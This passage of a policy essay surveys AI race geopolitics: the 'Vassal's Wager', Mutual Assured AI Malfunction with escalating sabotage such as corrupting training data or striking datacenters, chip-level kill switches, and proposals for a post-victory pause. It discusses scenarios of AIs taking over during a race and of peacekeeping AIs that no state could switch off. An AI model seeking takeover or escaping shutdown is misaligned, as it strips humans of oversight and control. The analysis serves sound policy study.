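Smaller states do badly in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, but the study predicts that superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. Other states can ally with one superpower, a strategy the study calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins, avoids a war, keeps control of its AI, and then chooses to respect an ally that cannot resist it.

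Starting assumptions largely depend on which experts one believes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert views into three groups. Some experts expect the first state to build superintelligence to dominate the rest. Others expect equally fast progress but think that people will lose control of the result. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without giving anyone a weapon that defeats all others. Many experts hedge between these views. A balance among states is easiest to imagine if the third group is right, while if people lose control of superintelligence, it may not matter which state was ahead.

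The probabilities in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* come from multiplying two guesses for each type of outcome.

| Aim of the leading project | Chance that it tries this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The author assigns the remaining 58 per cent to existential catastrophe, mostly because AIs take over while states are trying to beat each other. Several powers are a more likely outcome than one only because the author thinks a bid for sole power is a third as likely to end safely as an attempt to keep several powers. If both had a three in four chance of ending safely, one power would be twice as likely as several.

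The essay also uses "multipolar" loosely. In two of its four multipolar stories, the nuclear states put all frontier AI into a joint project, whose superintelligence serves all their governments. In another, the winner gives up its advantage and shares power with everyone. Bostrom would probably call the joint project a singleton, so even on the author's own numbers, the chance of several independent powers is below 25 per cent.

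The AI Futures Project gives a 40 per cent chance to a race in which the United States and China go at nearly full speed, and another 30 per cent to an even more reckless path. Both of its scenarios for the first kind of race end in conflict between the two countries. Like the essay's numbers, these are considered judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

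Deterrence might preserve a balance even if a lead would otherwise grow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can stop a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

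A rival has reason to carry out a threat to sabotage a superintelligence project whether the project would succeed or fail. A state that controls superintelligence can dominate its rivals, and one that loses control of it endangers everyone. A state that expects sabotage gains little by trying to build superintelligence, so the superpowers may already deter each other without a signed agreement.

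States could escalate in steps, starting with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. They would then turn to open cyberattacks on datacenters and power plants, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. These steps can deter a project only if rivals are able to see it, reach it and act in time.

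Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In *AI 2027*, however, the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the last Chinese spy by August 2027, just before the decisive months. Satellites could still find a large datacenter but could not show what its AIs were working on. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that AIs inspect the code on site and report only whether the operator is following the rules.

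Seeing a rival's progress can also cause the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, states attack because they can see that they are about to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same knowledge to keep the peace, because the leader will foresee the attack and hold back. Which of them is right depends on whether the leader believes the threat and can prove to its rivals that it has held back.

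No datacenter above ground can currently withstand a hypersonic missile. Hendrycks and colleagues write that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They would like states to agree not to fortify datacenters, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

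Cyberattacks are a less certain threat. In *AI 2027*, the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. A year later, with far better AI, US cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40 per cent. At that rate, a ten-month project would take about 17 months, which is a serious delay but hardly the malfunction that MAIM threatens. If cyberattacks cannot do more than this, MAIM depends on missiles, and threatening a nuclear power with a missile strike is much more dangerous.

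**Acting in time.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that fully automated research could fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, a leader would make five years of progress while a rival took six months to notice, confirm and decide. Governments have been slower than that. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that two years passed between a defector's revelations about the Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections. A leader might need to stall for only a few months, by offering concessions it could later ignore.

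Hendrycks and colleagues propose settling the steps of escalation in advance, so that each side knows what will provoke a response and has less to decide in a crisis. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope fear of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, which would then allow slower and safer AI development.

### Fixed targets and movable weights

The threat of a missile strike is strongest while a model is in training, because nobody can move a large training run out of range in time. Once the model is trained, its owner can quickly copy the weights to places the attacker can't reach, so a strike would destroy chips but not the model.

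A rival that wants to prevent a model from existing has to strike before training is complete, but it may be hard to tell when that will be. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 never finishes learning, and OpenBrain updates its weights every day, so there is always a recent version to save. Much of the reinforcement learning can also run at other sites, so less of the work is concentrated in one vulnerable place.

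After training, the useful targets are the chips on which copies could run. A rival can still cripple the project if the owner's chips are in a few datacenters, but if allies will lend the owner chips in ten countries, the rival has to threaten all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also list stealing the weights as a covert measure. Theft doesn't disable the owner's system, because the owner keeps its copy, but it helps preserve a balance by reducing the thief's lag behind the owner.

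Even a successful strike mostly delays its target. A wealthy state with a suitable building ready might replace a lost datacenter within months, judging by how quickly xAI built its Memphis site. In a close race, that delay would be enough to change who leads. If the leader is three months ahead and a rival's attack sets it back four, the rival takes the lead and becomes the next target. This suggests that sabotage could hold back both sides, as long as each can still attack the other.

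### Using chips as guarantees

States could build the threat into the hardware instead of relying on spies and missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch. In a stronger version, sometimes called mutually assured compute destruction, each state gives its rival a reliable way to disable its chips. It might let the rival hold a kill switch, or put its datacenters in a third country. A state that cheated would then lose its chips, which partly solves the commitment problem.

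The negotiators in *AI 2027* consider attaching a device to every advanced chip to report what the chip is computing. They would seal each chip and its device in a tamper-evident box that both states helped to design. The simplest alternative is to switch off all the chips, which inspectors can easily check.

Each side would still suspect the other of hiding some chips. *AI 2027* estimates that a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the earlier compute could do research about 5 per cent as fast. Such a cluster would matter little while large, monitored datacenters kept running, because it would stay far behind them, but it could be the most powerful in the world if everyone else had shut down. So although a complete shutdown is easier to verify, it gives a bigger reward for cheating.

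In *AI 2027*, talks between the United States and China fail because neither government trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in. Plan A assumes that the talks succeed and that the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy still roughly doubles every year under the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work.

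In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the US and Chinese governments would agree on who ends up stronger. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would be least willing to accept those terms. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections would not resolve this, because the dispute is over the terms rather than compliance with them.

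An agreement is easier to reach if both sides fear the technology more than each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the harm from losing control is greater than the expected benefit of supremacy. Suppose winning the race and keeping control is worth 100 to a state, a moratorium is worth 0, and the winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 100 minus 0.2 times the harm from losing control, so even a state that expects to win should prefer a moratorium if that harm is above 400.

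*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related argument about the United States. The belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage makes a race attractive. But if that belief is correct, and states care most about surviving, the race is also extremely dangerous because it invites a great-power war as well as loss of control.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

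### Spreading access and strengthening defence

Other proposals try to keep rivals close in capability without a treaty. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, and other American companies only approach the capability of OpenBrain's automated programmer in July. Under the rule, they could have rented Agent-2 about six months earlier. But OpenBrain would still have had more chips, and DeepCent would have gained nothing unless the rule covered sales to China. The rule is therefore better suited to preserving competition within a country than between hostile states.

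The Foresight Institute, a research charity, wants to make computer systems harder to take over. Its essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs apart. Each program gets access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one part does not get the rest. Vehicles protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. If AI developers and power companies built their systems this way, a leader could no longer count on one flaw to disable a rival.

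The essay also calls for bounties for AI systems that find flaws, and for the US National Security Agency to disclose flaws it has kept for its own use. Foresight's grants in this area total $3 million to $5 million a year. American private investment in AI is more than 50,000 times as large, so the work would need much richer backers to affect a race.

One commenter on the essay adds that having more AIs raises the chance that at least one is well aligned, but also the chance that at least one is badly aligned. People might be too weak to defeat either of two superintelligences but strong enough to decide a conflict between them. Both AIs would then have a reason to treat people well, unless they preferred to settle their conflict and divide the gains.

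Deterrence could also involve more than two states. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement among middle powers that would not need the superpowers' cooperation at the start. Together they would have more leverage than any of them has alone, including chip-making equipment, markets and in some cases nuclear weapons. But the earlier study by the same group warns that nuclear threats are poorly suited to this purpose, because the line that triggers them would be vague and they cannot be carried out on a small scale. Supply restrictions are easier to increase gradually, but they work only until the superpowers can make their own chips, so the middle powers would have to organise within a few years.

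### Less time for safety

Any proposal that keeps rivals close also leaves the leader less time to check its own systems. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. With an 18-month lead, OpenBrain could have spent a year checking Agent-4 and still been ahead.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies should take the opportunity to secure a large lead over China in AI. They might be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if they stopped China from evading export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic also thinks such a lead would help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

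A large lead does not guarantee that the leader will spend the extra time on safety. The leader might never get that time, because a rival state that expected to fall two years behind would have more reason to sabotage it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of being overtaken could also push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. A verified agreement to slow down is the only one of these proposals that would give both sides more time, but it is also the hardest to negotiate.

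### Planning a pause for after one side has won

Some people who expect a balance to fail would rather stop AI development now, by agreement. If that does not happen and one country or coalition becomes able to disarm the rest, they want it to stop there, without building superintelligence. Nobody else could then threaten to overtake it, so the usual excuse for rushing would no longer apply.

Their main argument is that AI doesn't need to be as capable or as trustworthy to keep the peace as it does to build superintelligence. Large numbers of AIs at about the level of human experts might be enough to watch for forbidden weapons and prevent anyone from restarting the race. These AIs would have narrow orders that are fairly easy to state. An AI that repeatedly designs its own successors, however, has to preserve human values through changes that no person can follow.

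One version of the pause schedules the next increase in AI capability for 100 years later and the first interstellar colony ship for 200 years later. Each goes ahead unless 80 per cent of people vote against it when its date comes. The fixed dates are meant to keep the pause from becoming permanent through neglect.

Critics reply that a ruler who had just won control of the world might care more about keeping it than about following any schedule. They also ask why anyone should trust AIs to police the world for a century but not to design a safe successor. Supporters answer that an army of ordinary, well-meaning people could keep the peace even though they could not create a perfect society.

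A treaty between several powers could establish the same pause, but to be secure it would need peacekeeping AIs that no member could switch off and that were stronger than any government's forces. A state that accepted them would give up its ability to defend itself before it could know whether the AIs would follow their orders.
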